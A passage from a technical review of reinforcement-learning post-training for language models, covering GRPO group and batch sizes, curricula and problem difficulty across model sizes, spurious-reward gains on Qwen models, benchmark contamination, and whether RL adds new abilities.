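| Cheng and colleagues, main comparison | Total rollouts, problems per update | Batch size, updates, learning rate | Best group size rises with the budget |
| Khatri and colleagues | Batch size | Problems per update | 8 to 32 about equal |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Total rollouts, learning rate | Batch size, updates | 32 usually beats 512 |
| Tan and colleagues, at equal compute | Compute, learning rate | Amount of training data | Best group size depends on the budget |
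| *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* | Updates, problems per update | Total rollouts | 16 slightly better than 4 |

The Snake result roughly matches the square-root prediction for a fixed learning rate. Groups of 512 make the batch 16 times as large as groups of 32, so they should need about four times as many rollouts to make the same progress. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ on the easiest version of the game, groups of 32 reached an average return of 0.587 after 6,144 rollouts. In a separate, longer run at the same rate, groups of 512 reached 0.585 after 25,600 rollouts, or 4.2 times as many. The match is this close partly by luck, since each figure comes from a single run. But it suggests that much of the small groups' advantage at this rate came from using the same learning rate for both group sizes.

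Raising the learning rate did not solve the large group's problem, however. At 10⁻⁵, groups of 512 quickly reached a return of 0.613 on the easiest version, then collapsed to 0.015 before the run ended. Groups of 32 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ reached 0.900. With only 12 updates, the larger group needed big steps to make progress, but the steps at 10⁻⁵ were too big for stable training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also found the small group ahead on all three difficulty levels after 25,600 rollouts, but only at the lowest learning rate. Their results show that small groups are the better choice for a very small budget, but don't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results at budgets large enough for groups of 512 to make hundreds of updates.

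Tan and colleagues also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every group size. If their batch size of 512 counts problems, the number of rollouts per update rose from 2,048 to 16,384 as the group size grew from 4 to 32. Under the square-root rule, the learning rate for the largest groups should then have been almost three times the rate for the smallest. Adjusting it might have made large groups competitive at smaller budgets.

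Li and colleagues compared groups of 8 and 16 rollouts, counting only the rollouts that remained after they discarded unanimous groups. They chose problems that the model solved about half the time. On such problems, nearly every group of 8 already contains both right and wrong answers, so doubling the group size can hardly increase the learning signal. Group size could matter more on a set with many hard problems.

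### Group size outside mathematics

Nearly all studies of group size use only maths problems. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to decide whether posts and accounts broke Meta's rules. On one task, the score rose from 0.17 with groups of 8 rollouts to 0.65 with groups of 64, then fell to 0.55 with groups of 128. On a second task, it rose from 0.53 with groups of 8 to 0.63 with groups of 32, then stayed about the same with larger groups.

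Increasing the batch size on the first task had a similar effect to increasing the group size. With 90% of its accusations correct, the model caught 18% of violations at a batch size of 128, 81% at 1,024 and 85% at 2,048. A batch size of 4,096 brought no further gain. The two effects may partly be the same, because larger groups also make the batch larger unless the number of examples falls.

These differences are far larger than those in maths. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that increasing the group size from 8 to 128 raised pass@1 on GSM8K only from 52.8% to 55.3%. A team that took its group size from maths research could therefore lose much more performance on a task like content moderation than the maths results suggest.

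### Groups of 512 on a model that had stopped improving

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a separate project led by NVIDIA, used very large groups to restart a stalled run. The 1.5B model had already trained for 3,000 steps with groups of 16. Continuing with the same group size brought no lasting improvement, and the model's maths score eventually fell. With groups of 512, the score rose again.

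Their theoretical argument concerns correct answers that the model does not sample. Probabilities add up to 1, so making a sampled answer more likely takes probability away from others, including correct ones. An answer with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, but a 0.6% chance of not appearing in 512. With larger groups, fewer correct answers lose probability because they were not sampled. The proof covers a single update in a simplified model that chooses one token.

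A simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, 10,000 of them correct, showed the same effect. With small groups, some correct tokens became less likely during training, while with very large groups none did. But every run had 1,000 updates, so a run with groups of 512 used 32 times as many samples as one with groups of 16. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that extra samples help than that larger groups do.

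The experiment on the real model is stronger evidence because *BroRL* compares the two approaches over equal training time. Larger groups were discarded less often, since the training program discards unanimous groups and large groups are rarely unanimous. Generating more answers at once also nearly doubled the number produced per second.

The team reduced the number of problems per update from 512 to 128, but the larger groups still made the batch eight times bigger, increasing it from 8,192 to 65,536 rollouts. The improvement could therefore come from the larger batch as well as the larger groups. A run with groups of 16 and 4,096 problems per update would separate the two effects. Either way, the stall at 3,000 steps came from the recipe, not the 1.5B model. A sigmoid fitted to the original run would have given a ceiling that the same model later passed.

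### What has been tested above 8B?

The square-root rule has the best evidence on larger models, from Li and colleagues' runs with a 30B mixture-of-experts model. But those runs were short, and the model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so the rule may also need checking on large dense models.

The evidence on group size comes almost entirely from smaller models. Cheng and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues varied the group size only at 7B, and *BroRL* used a 1.5B model. Khatri and colleagues successfully trained the larger Llama-4 Scout, but they varied the batch and group sizes only on their 8B model. Li and colleagues compared group sizes of 8 and 16 at 30B, but these are too close together to show whether a large model would benefit from groups of 64 or 512.

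A larger model also starts with higher pass rates, so some problems that were hard for the proxy will be easy for the target. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the best group size was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. If that pattern holds across model sizes, a group size chosen on a small model could be too small for a larger one trained on the same problems. None of these studies has repeated a full sweep of group sizes on a much larger model to test this.

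## Do results survive a change of curriculum or problem difficulty?

A team that moves from a small proxy model to a larger target model usually keeps the same training problems, but their difficulty changes because it depends on the model. This can affect which settings keep training stable, which order of problems works best, and how soon the model runs out of problems it can learn from.

### The same list is a different curriculum for a larger model

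The table shows three invented problems and three models of increasing size. Each cell gives the model's pass rate, then the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers and so gives a learning signal.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 60% (98%) | 95% (34%) | 99.5% (4%) |
| Problem B | 5% (34%) | 60% (98%) | 95% (34%) |
| Problem C | 0.5% (4%) | 5% (34%) | 60% (98%) |

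When trained in the order A, B, C, the small model gets its most useful problem first and ends on one it almost never solves. The large model learns almost nothing at the start and most at the end. Using the same easy-to-hard order on the large model is therefore a different experiment, even if that order works well on the small one.

About 34% of groups are mixed at pass rates of both 5% and 95%, but they train the model differently. At 5%, a mixed group usually contains one correct answer with an advantage of +2.65, so the model learns to repeat a rare success. At 95%, it usually contains one wrong answer with an advantage of −2.65, so the model learns to avoid a rare mistake.

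Problem difficulty varies even between models of similar size. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled up to 256 answers to each of 1,948 maths problems and recorded how many attempts a model needed before its first success. They called a problem hard if the first success took between 9 and 32 attempts on average. By this definition, 18% of the problems were hard for Qwen2.5-7B, 27% for its instruct version and 7% for Qwen3-8B. The labels also went out of date quickly. After one round of training, the instruct model solved 1,070 problems at the first attempt, up from 141.

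Researchers often take their difficulty labels from a model other than the one they are training. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on coding problems they had sorted by how often GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, solved them in its low-reasoning mode. A problem that GPT-OSS solves half the time may be very hard for an 8B model.

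Tan and colleagues sorted their maths problems from easy to hard by the pass rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used that order for every model from 0.5B to 72B, so difficulty rose with compute in every run. The harder problems were of suitable difficulty for the largest models, but the smallest could rarely solve them. This could flatten the small models' curves and steepen the large models', so some of the increase in slope that they attribute to size may come from the order of the problems. Repeating a few runs with the problems in random order would show how much.

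Instead of borrowing difficulty labels, a team can measure pass rates on the target model, but this takes many rollouts. Sancaktar and colleagues found that estimates from 8 attempts per problem were noisy, so they used 32. For 50,000 problems, that means 1.6 million rollouts, about a tenth of the number in the longest ScaleRL run but 13 times the number in many of Li and colleagues' 30B runs. Recording pass rates during training adds almost no compute, since the run generates the rollouts anyway.

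### Regularisation that helps on easy problems can break training on hard ones

Cheng and colleagues tested two common additions to the GRPO objective on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices spread out. On their easy problems, where entropy collapse was the main danger, using both gave the highest reward. On their hard problems, both terms made training unstable, and the best run used neither.

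Part of the reason may be that hard problems rarely give a reward signal. At a pass rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer, so every rollout in them gets the same reward. The entropy bonus still applies to these rollouts and pushes the model towards more random answers. Cheng and colleagues removed the entropy bonus and a second loss term from groups with identical rewards, which reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. They also blame the strong push towards rare successes, since a single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.9.

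It is therefore risky to copy regularisation settings from a small proxy model to a larger one. If a team drops both terms because they destabilise a small model on hard problems, a larger model that finds the same problems easy may lose entropy too soon. For sets that mix easy and hard problems, Cheng and colleagues recommend leaving both terms out, because instability is the greater danger.

They also tested the effect of the mixture itself by training the same 7B model on three sets of 5,000 problems, with group sizes of 8 and 64. The hard problems were ones the model had failed in all 128 attempts.

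| Training set | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hard problems only | Large losses on easier problems |
| Half hard, half easy | Most of the forgetting disappears, with a small loss on hard problems |
| Half hard, a quarter easy, a quarter very easy | No benefit over the second set, and sometimes worse on both easy and hard problems |

The very easy problems had starting pass rates of 60 to 90%. A larger target model might solve the "easy" half of the second set at that rate, in which case many problems in a mixture that helped the proxy would be of little use to the target. A team could keep the proportions the same by choosing new problems in each pass-rate range, as measured on the target.

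### Does the order of the problems matter?

Sancaktar and colleagues tested several ways of ordering coding problems by difficulty on Qwen3-8B Base, with three seeds. GPT-OSS wrote easier versions of 1,012 hard problems, giving 1,012 chains of an easy, a medium and a hard problem built around the same task. The control set contained unrelated problems with the same distribution of difficulty. Training on the chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems, but differences on outside benchmarks were marginal, whether the run switched difficulty levels abruptly, gradually or not at all.

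Training on only one difficulty level made a clearer difference. Models trained only on easy problems improved quickly at first, while those trained only on medium problems took slightly longer but did as well or better overall. Training only on hard problems led to slow progress and lower coding scores, though the model stayed competitive on maths.

A second experiment used a larger and less balanced set, with 10,000 easy problems and 2,220 hard ones. The conventional schedule moved from easy to medium to hard problems over 40,000 steps. Two reversed schedules, one starting with medium problems and the other with hard ones, moved to easier problems. The conventional schedule learned fastest and did best on easy test problems but tended to fall behind on harder ones. Starting with medium problems gave more balanced results and higher scores on medium test problems, but helped little on the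 hardest. Starting with hard problems was slower, and the results varied much more between seeds.

Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that training on easy problems reduces the entropy the model later needs to explore harder ones. But after the medium-first run moved to easier problems, its scores on medium and hard test problems levelled off or, in some cases, fell slightly. The benefit may therefore come from the medium problems themselves, and the paper does not settle whether the reversed order beats training on medium problems alone.

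Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, reached a different conclusion with a much smaller model. They built a 107-million-parameter model from scratch, so they knew everything in its pre-training data. The data consisted of generated stories in which people sell, lend or break objects and have various family relationships. There were four kinds of task:

- Deductive tasks ask for an object's state after a series of events.
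- Abductive tasks ask for a missing event.
- Inductive tasks ask for the rule behind a family relationship.
- Analogy tasks ask the model to apply a relationship to new people.

Difficulty depended on depth, which is the number of events that affect the object, and complexity, which is the amount of distracting material around those events. Pre-training covered only shallow, simple stories. Zhu and colleagues then ran GRPO on 220,000 tasks, either mixing all difficulty levels throughout or moving from easy to hard in blocks. The table shows how many points higher pass@1 was with mixing than with three blocks.

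| Tasks | Blocks by complexity | Blocks by depth |
|---|---|---|
| All | +3.7 | +6.1 |
| Deductive | +4.9 | +7.5 |
| Abductive | +5.3 | +10.1 |
| Inductive | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Analogy | −0.8 | +0.8 |

On the deductive and abductive tasks, splitting the run into more blocks made the results even worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since each new block can overwrite what the model learned from the last. Easy-to-hard runs kept more of their gains on hard tasks, and hard-to-easy runs kept more on easy tasks, which suggests that the final block has the most influence. Drawing 20% of the training data from earlier tasks helped mainly on easier tasks.

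The coding results do not fit that account well, because the conventional schedule spent its last 10,000 steps entirely on hard problems and the model still tended to do worse on the harder tests. One possible reason is that the 8B model had too little entropy left by then to find correct answers. The evaluations also differ, since Zhu and colleagues tested every combination of depth and complexity equally, which favours a model that trained evenly on all of them. Their result also comes from one run per schedule, and their confidence intervals cover only the sampling of test answers.

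### Adapting the difficulty as the model improves

A training program can keep measuring which problems are difficult for the model instead of fixing their order in advance. Cai and colleagues did this in three rounds with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they first sampled up to 256 answers per problem. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, mostly for problems near the limit of what the model being trained could solve. Last, they ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

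After three rounds, average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, while with plain GRPO it was 0.5 points lower. Before training, 538 test cases across the five models had gone unsolved in 256 attempts. After training, 226 of these were solvable, while 38 other cases went from solvable to unsolvable. Whether such gains count as new abilities is a separate debate.

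These results are weak evidence about curricula, because Cai and colleagues did not test the choice of problems and the teacher's solutions separately. In the first round on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 77% of the problems were medium or hard, for which the paper's rule recommends training on a wide range. The run instead used only problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Those should give GRPO almost nothing to learn from, yet first-attempt successes rose from 141 to 1,070 in this round. The teacher's solutions, or practice with the expected answer format, seem a more likely cause than the choice of problems.

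The benefit also varied widely between models of almost the same size. The method's average lead over plain GRPO in pass@256 across the three benchmarks was 22 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 16 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 3 for Qwen3-8B. Plain GRPO was better for Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks. Results from one of these models would therefore have been a poor predictor of results from another. The pass@1 results are harder to use because the paper gives two different figures for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

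A simpler adaptive schedule has only two stages. The developers of one large open-weight model began with moderately difficult problems, then switched to ones that the model had failed in all eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. When they tested this on a smaller experimental model, a run that stayed on moderate problems levelled off on AIME 2024, while a run that switched kept improving. Many of the problems that the smaller model failed eight times would be easier for the large one, so a team should reapply the selection rule to the target model instead of reusing the same problems.

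The rule also needs enough rollouts, because small groups rarely contain a correct answer to such hard problems. A second stage that fails with groups of 8 might therefore work with groups of 64.

### Which patterns appeared at more than one size

Zhu and colleagues repeated their whole pipeline, including pre-training, at three other model sizes. The table shows pass@1 after RL on one mixture of depths and complexities.

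| Tasks | 51M | 107M | 524M | 1.02B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 20.7% | 23.5% | 31.9% | 33.5% |
| Deductive | 46.6% | 55.9% | 62.4% | 65.5% |
| Inductive | 75.6% | 75.9% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| Analogy | 85.4% | 82.3% | 95.5% | 96.2% |

Abductive tasks were the hardest at every model size, and they stayed the hardest when Zhu and colleagues changed the model's architecture. They were also the hardest for all 18 existing models that the team tested with three worked examples in the prompt. Kimi-K2.6, the best of these models overall, scored 83% on deductive tasks and 26% on abductive ones. The pattern therefore extends beyond the small models, although the existing models had no training on these stories.

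Zhu and colleagues tested the curriculum only at 107M parameters. They also tested only at that size when they found that training on a range of both depth and complexity beats varying just one of them, and that training on analogy tasks raises pass@1 much more than pass@128. They state that their experiment across four model sizes covers only the differences between kinds of task.

Even at 107M, the ranking of training mixtures may depend on the amount of RL. Scores rose as the number of tasks increased from 22,000 to 440,000, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the ranking can change at larger budgets. A larger model would also start RL with different pass rates on the same stories. Repeating only the mixed and three-block runs at 1B would test whether a model with more capacity forgets less between blocks.

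### Dropping problems the model has already solved

ScaleRL's only curriculum rule is to drop a problem permanently once its pass rate reaches 90%. In their abstract, Khatri and colleagues list curriculum among the choices that mainly affect efficiency and do not materially change the ceiling. But in their figure comparing this rule with ordinary sampling, the run that drops problems has a higher ceiling.

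The two statements are compatible if the rise is small, but the test may not distinguish a higher ceiling from faster learning very well. Most of the design trials stopped soon after the standard recipe's midpoint, so there was little of the curve's upper bend to fit. The results suggest that the rule helped an 8B model on this dataset, but leave some doubt about whether the advantage would last.

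The model can still learn from a problem with a pass rate of 90%. With 16 rollouts, about 82% of groups contain at least one wrong answer, although the typical update is only about 60% as large as at a pass rate of 50%. Under the rule, this weaker signal is lost, but the rollouts go to problems where the model has more to learn.

The same threshold could remove many more problems from a larger model's training set. Suppose a run starts with 50,000 problems, and the proxy soon masters 10,000 of them while the target masters 35,000. The proxy has 40,000 problems left and the target has 15,000, so the target trains on each remaining problem more than two and a half times as often. The target could then overfit at a run length that was safe for the proxy.

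Permanent removal also assumes that the model will not forget how to solve the dropped problems. In Cheng and colleagues' small-group runs, the model got much worse at some problems, but it had started well below the 90% threshold on those, so the runs do not show that ScaleRL's rule causes forgetting. Periodically testing a sample of the dropped problems would show whether the model forgets them.

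### How often can a run repeat its problems?

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of repeating problems by training on fewer distinct problems while keeping the total amount of training, the distribution of difficulty and the easy-to-hard order the same. Performance did not decline significantly with up to 25 repeats of each problem, but at 100 repeats the model clearly overfitted. For a run that presents 50,000 problems in total, 25 repeats would mean 2,000 distinct problems and 100 would mean 500.

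The longest ScaleRL run probably stayed below the first of those limits. It made 7,400 updates with a batch size of 2,048 rollouts. With the usual 16 rollouts per problem, it would have used each of its 52,000 training problems about 18 times on average. Dropping solved problems would have raised the average for the remaining ones. The limit could be anywhere from 25 to 100 repeats, and it may differ for models that learn faster from each problem.

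More distinct problems do not always help. Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 and on 81,000 real coding problems, and the gains levelled off early in both cases. The smaller set plus 20,000 synthetic problems gave better results than the larger set on most coding measures, with the same number of training steps. They conclude that the variety of problems matters more than their number.

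They also checked this finding on other models, which they did not do for the curricula. Adding synthetic problems improved coding scores for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the trend was the same for Qwen2.5-32B, with two seeds. Maths scores rose for Llama and the 32B model but stayed level or fell slightly for Qwen3-8B. An experiment on Qwen3-8B alone would therefore have predicted the coding benefit in the other two models but missed the maths benefit.

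### Raising the length limit in stages

Some recipes begin RL with a low limit on answer length, so that rollouts take less compute, and raise the limit in later stages. The developers who tested the two-stage difficulty schedule compared this approach with training at the full limit of 64,000 tokens from the start, again on their smaller model. The staged run lost performance early and never fully recovered, even after it reached the full limit.

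Their explanation is that the model had already learned from worked solutions, before RL, to write answers of up to 64,000 tokens, and the shorter limits made it unlearn this. A base model that still writes short answers has not learned this, so a short first stage might not harm it. The JustRL results at 1.5B also favour a single stage, but those models had also learned to reason at length before RL.

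A larger model may also write longer answers than its proxy, as most of the larger models did in Tan and colleagues' runs. A first-stage limit that cuts off 2% of the proxy's answers could then cut off far more of the target's. A team can check this before training by sampling answers from the target at the full limit and counting how many exceed the first-stage limit.

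## Which findings belong to one base model and not to the method?

Many of the RL runs described so far started from Qwen models, which come in many sizes and improve a lot when trained on maths. If a finding depends on a trait specific to those models, repeating the experiment on a larger Qwen model will not reveal that dependence. In 2025, for example, researchers found that RL raised Qwen's maths scores even when the rewards had nothing to do with correct answers.

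### Random rewards that raised maths scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with GRPO on the same maths problems and changed only the reward. Besides the usual reward for correct answers, they tried four others:

- Majority vote rewards the answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts.
- The format reward goes to any response that puts an answer in the expected box, right or wrong.
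- The incorrect reward goes only to responses that match a particular wrong answer, one the model itself tends to give.
- The random reward gives each response a 50% chance of scoring 1.

Wu, Wang and colleagues later made a similar comparison on a general-purpose Qwen model and a Llama model in *Mirage or Method?* (2025). The table shows how many points each model's MATH-500 score changed. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B results come from Shao and colleagues, and the other two models' results come from Wu, Wang and colleagues.

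| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before RL | 49.4% | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | +28.6 | +5.2 |
| Incorrect answers | +24.1 | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Random | +21.4 | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Format only | +13.8 | +14.5 | −1.0 |

Shao and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but random rewards lowered Llama's score. They also trained two versions of OLMo2-7B, an open model from Ai2, and only correct rewards improved them significantly.

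The effect was weaker in smaller models. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems. The effect was also weaker on newer problems. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of all these models, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

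### How can a random reward change anything?

Under GRPO, a random reward raises the probability of any given response as often as it lowers it. The reward doesn't favour correct responses, even if many of the rewarded ones are correct, because just as many of the penalised ones are.

Shao and colleagues suggest that, because clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, random updates could on average favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, tends to write Python code while solving a maths problem and then make up the output, since it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, and those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

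Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If responses with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the total gain. Shao and colleagues also made the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which added 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

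Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its responses before training, but it did better without code. When a reward reduced its code use, 94% of the gain came from problems on which the model stopped using code. RL therefore improved two Qwen models of the same size in opposite ways, by reducing code use in this one and increasing it in the other.

The evidence that clipping causes the gains from random rewards is mixed. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, though some runs still improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* derives a limit on the bias from clipping and concludes that this bias is too small to act as a learning signal. The paper also reports gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a 32B reasoning model. It attributes these gains to the models' strength, because a more accurate model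 gives fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

### A starting score that may have been too low

Some of the apparent gain may come from how researchers measured the model before RL training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original paper, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the same final scores would be gains of 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct ones.

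The model is sensitive to its prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that adding irrelevant placeholder text improved its MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. RL can raise a score like this by teaching the model to cope with the test's prompt, which is useful but is weak evidence of better reasoning. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

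### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen's pre-training data contained the benchmark, a problem known as contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the model, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly.

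They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that contamination explains the earlier gains, because a model that was merely good at maths should have improved here too.

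The first experiment is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500. The second is weaker evidence about why random rewards work, because evaluating a long expression to many decimal places takes different skills from solving a competition problem. A model could be good at one and poor at the other without having memorised either.

Another possibility is that Qwen's skill falls between memorising a test and being good at maths. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, suggests that Qwen's developers may have trained it on benchmark problems with the numbers changed. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers, but stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story.

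### Is the model already good at the task?

Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that model-task alignment is what matters, meaning how well the model can already do the task, which they measure by pass@k before training. To separate alignment from contamination, they used Operation, a set of problems about newly defined mathematical operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could exactly complete any problem from a truncated version, but both had a high pass@k.

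Random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%, so contamination is not necessary for such gains. But Llama's improvement may have little to do with reasoning, because rewarding format alone added 8.4 points, almost as much as the 8.8 from random rewards.

Before training, Qwen and Llama almost always failed logic puzzles from SynLogic. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama's from 0.8% to 21.0%, so both models could learn the task. With random rewards, Qwen reached only 10.2% and Llama fell to zero.

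Wu, Wang and colleagues used the same approach to check three other surprising results, for which the evidence came mostly from Qwen models on maths problems. The first is that training on a single problem can nearly match training on a full set. The second is that a model can improve through test-time RL, which trains on the test questions and treats the model's most common answer as correct. The third is that a model can learn from its wrong answers alone, by making them less likely.

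| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Full set, correct rewards | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| One selected problem | 65.2% | 0.8% | 30.3% | 0.8% |
| Test-time RL | 62.1% | 1.8% | 41.2% | 0.8% |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7% | 1.5% | 36.9% | 0.0% |

All three methods worked for Qwen on maths and failed for both models on the puzzles. Llama's maths results fit the theory less well. Wu, Wang and colleagues class Llama as weakly aligned on maths, yet test-time RL raised its score by 8.7 points, and learning from wrong answers alone gave most of the normal gain. Training on one problem did not help it, although a smaller Llama model improved greatly when Hu and colleagues trained it on one problem. A model's ability before training seems to matter, but the categories "strong" and "weak"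 are too coarse to predict each result.

Tolerance of wrong labels varies in a similar way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen coped with up to 70% wrong labels on maths and science, but its performance suffered at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama's. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of labels wrong. With 90% wrong, about 120 correct labels remained, and the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. A team that measured tolerance on Qwen and maths could badly overestimate how many checker errors its own training run can tolerate.

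The training prompts matter too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts and on 10,000 varied prompts. They conclude that the narrow set can improve a model that already tends to answer correctly, while the broad set makes its output more random and damages its abilities. The sets differed in both size and variety, so either could have contributed.

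### The same rollouts on two checkpoints of one model

Comparisons between Qwen and Llama change the architecture, the pre-training data and the developer all at once. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two checkpoints of the same 7B model, OLMo-2. The first is from the end of its main pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens. The second is from 5 billion tokens later, after Ai2 had switched to a smaller, more carefully chosen data mixture.

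Mao and colleagues collected rollouts from each checkpoint in advance and gave the rollouts random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each collection, keeping the rewards the same. Each row of the table averages 16 runs, tested on generated school-level maths problems.

| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points |
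| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the difference must come from its weights. It can't come from model size, architecture, or the number of wrong answers that happened to get a reward, which was the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The rollouts also mattered, since both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's rollouts. The extra pre-training added about 0.1% to the tokens the model had already seen, which suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

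The later checkpoint was also more accurate before RL, which might be enough to explain its larger gains. But Mao and colleagues found two other checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before training, and in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Models with the same test score before RL can therefore differ greatly in how much they learn from it.

Individual results varied widely around the average gains. One run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%. In a separate experiment with ordinary RL and random rewards, Mao and colleagues trained twelve checkpoints from this second stage of pre-training. The average change per checkpoint ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. The checkpoint they used in the comparison above gained the most, so it is an unusually favourable case.

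In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, scores never went above 23%. The model had no problems to learn from in either case, so the successful runs probably brought out a way of answering that it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be as superficial as producing correct responses more reliably.

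None of these explanations accounts for every result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

If random rewards only strengthen existing habits, correct rewards might do much the same. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL adds no reasoning that the base model can't already produce. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) recounts their finding that RL raised pass@1, but the base model had the higher pass@k once k reached the hundreds. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, at most 1% of the problems were solved only by the RL model.

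RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and RL raises A to 95% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 then rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. RL can have this effect on B if correct answers to B seldom appear in small groups of rollouts.

Pass@k at very large k is an imperfect measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is also of little practical use if no one can tell which attempt is right.

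ProRL, the main reply, reports that prolonged training did expand the set of problems a 1.5B model could solve. On this view, most RL runs stop too early. But a model this small leaves more problems unsolved than a large one, so it has more room to expand. The curriculum of Cai and colleagues also made some unsolved problems solvable, but it included solutions from a teacher model.

Yang compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which had already learned to reason at length. Each model had eight attempts at each physics and maths problem. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts. **Finishing** means giving an answer before the token limit, and **reliability** means being right more often among finished answers. **Reach** means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing each one, minus the reverse cases, where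 only the starting model succeeds.

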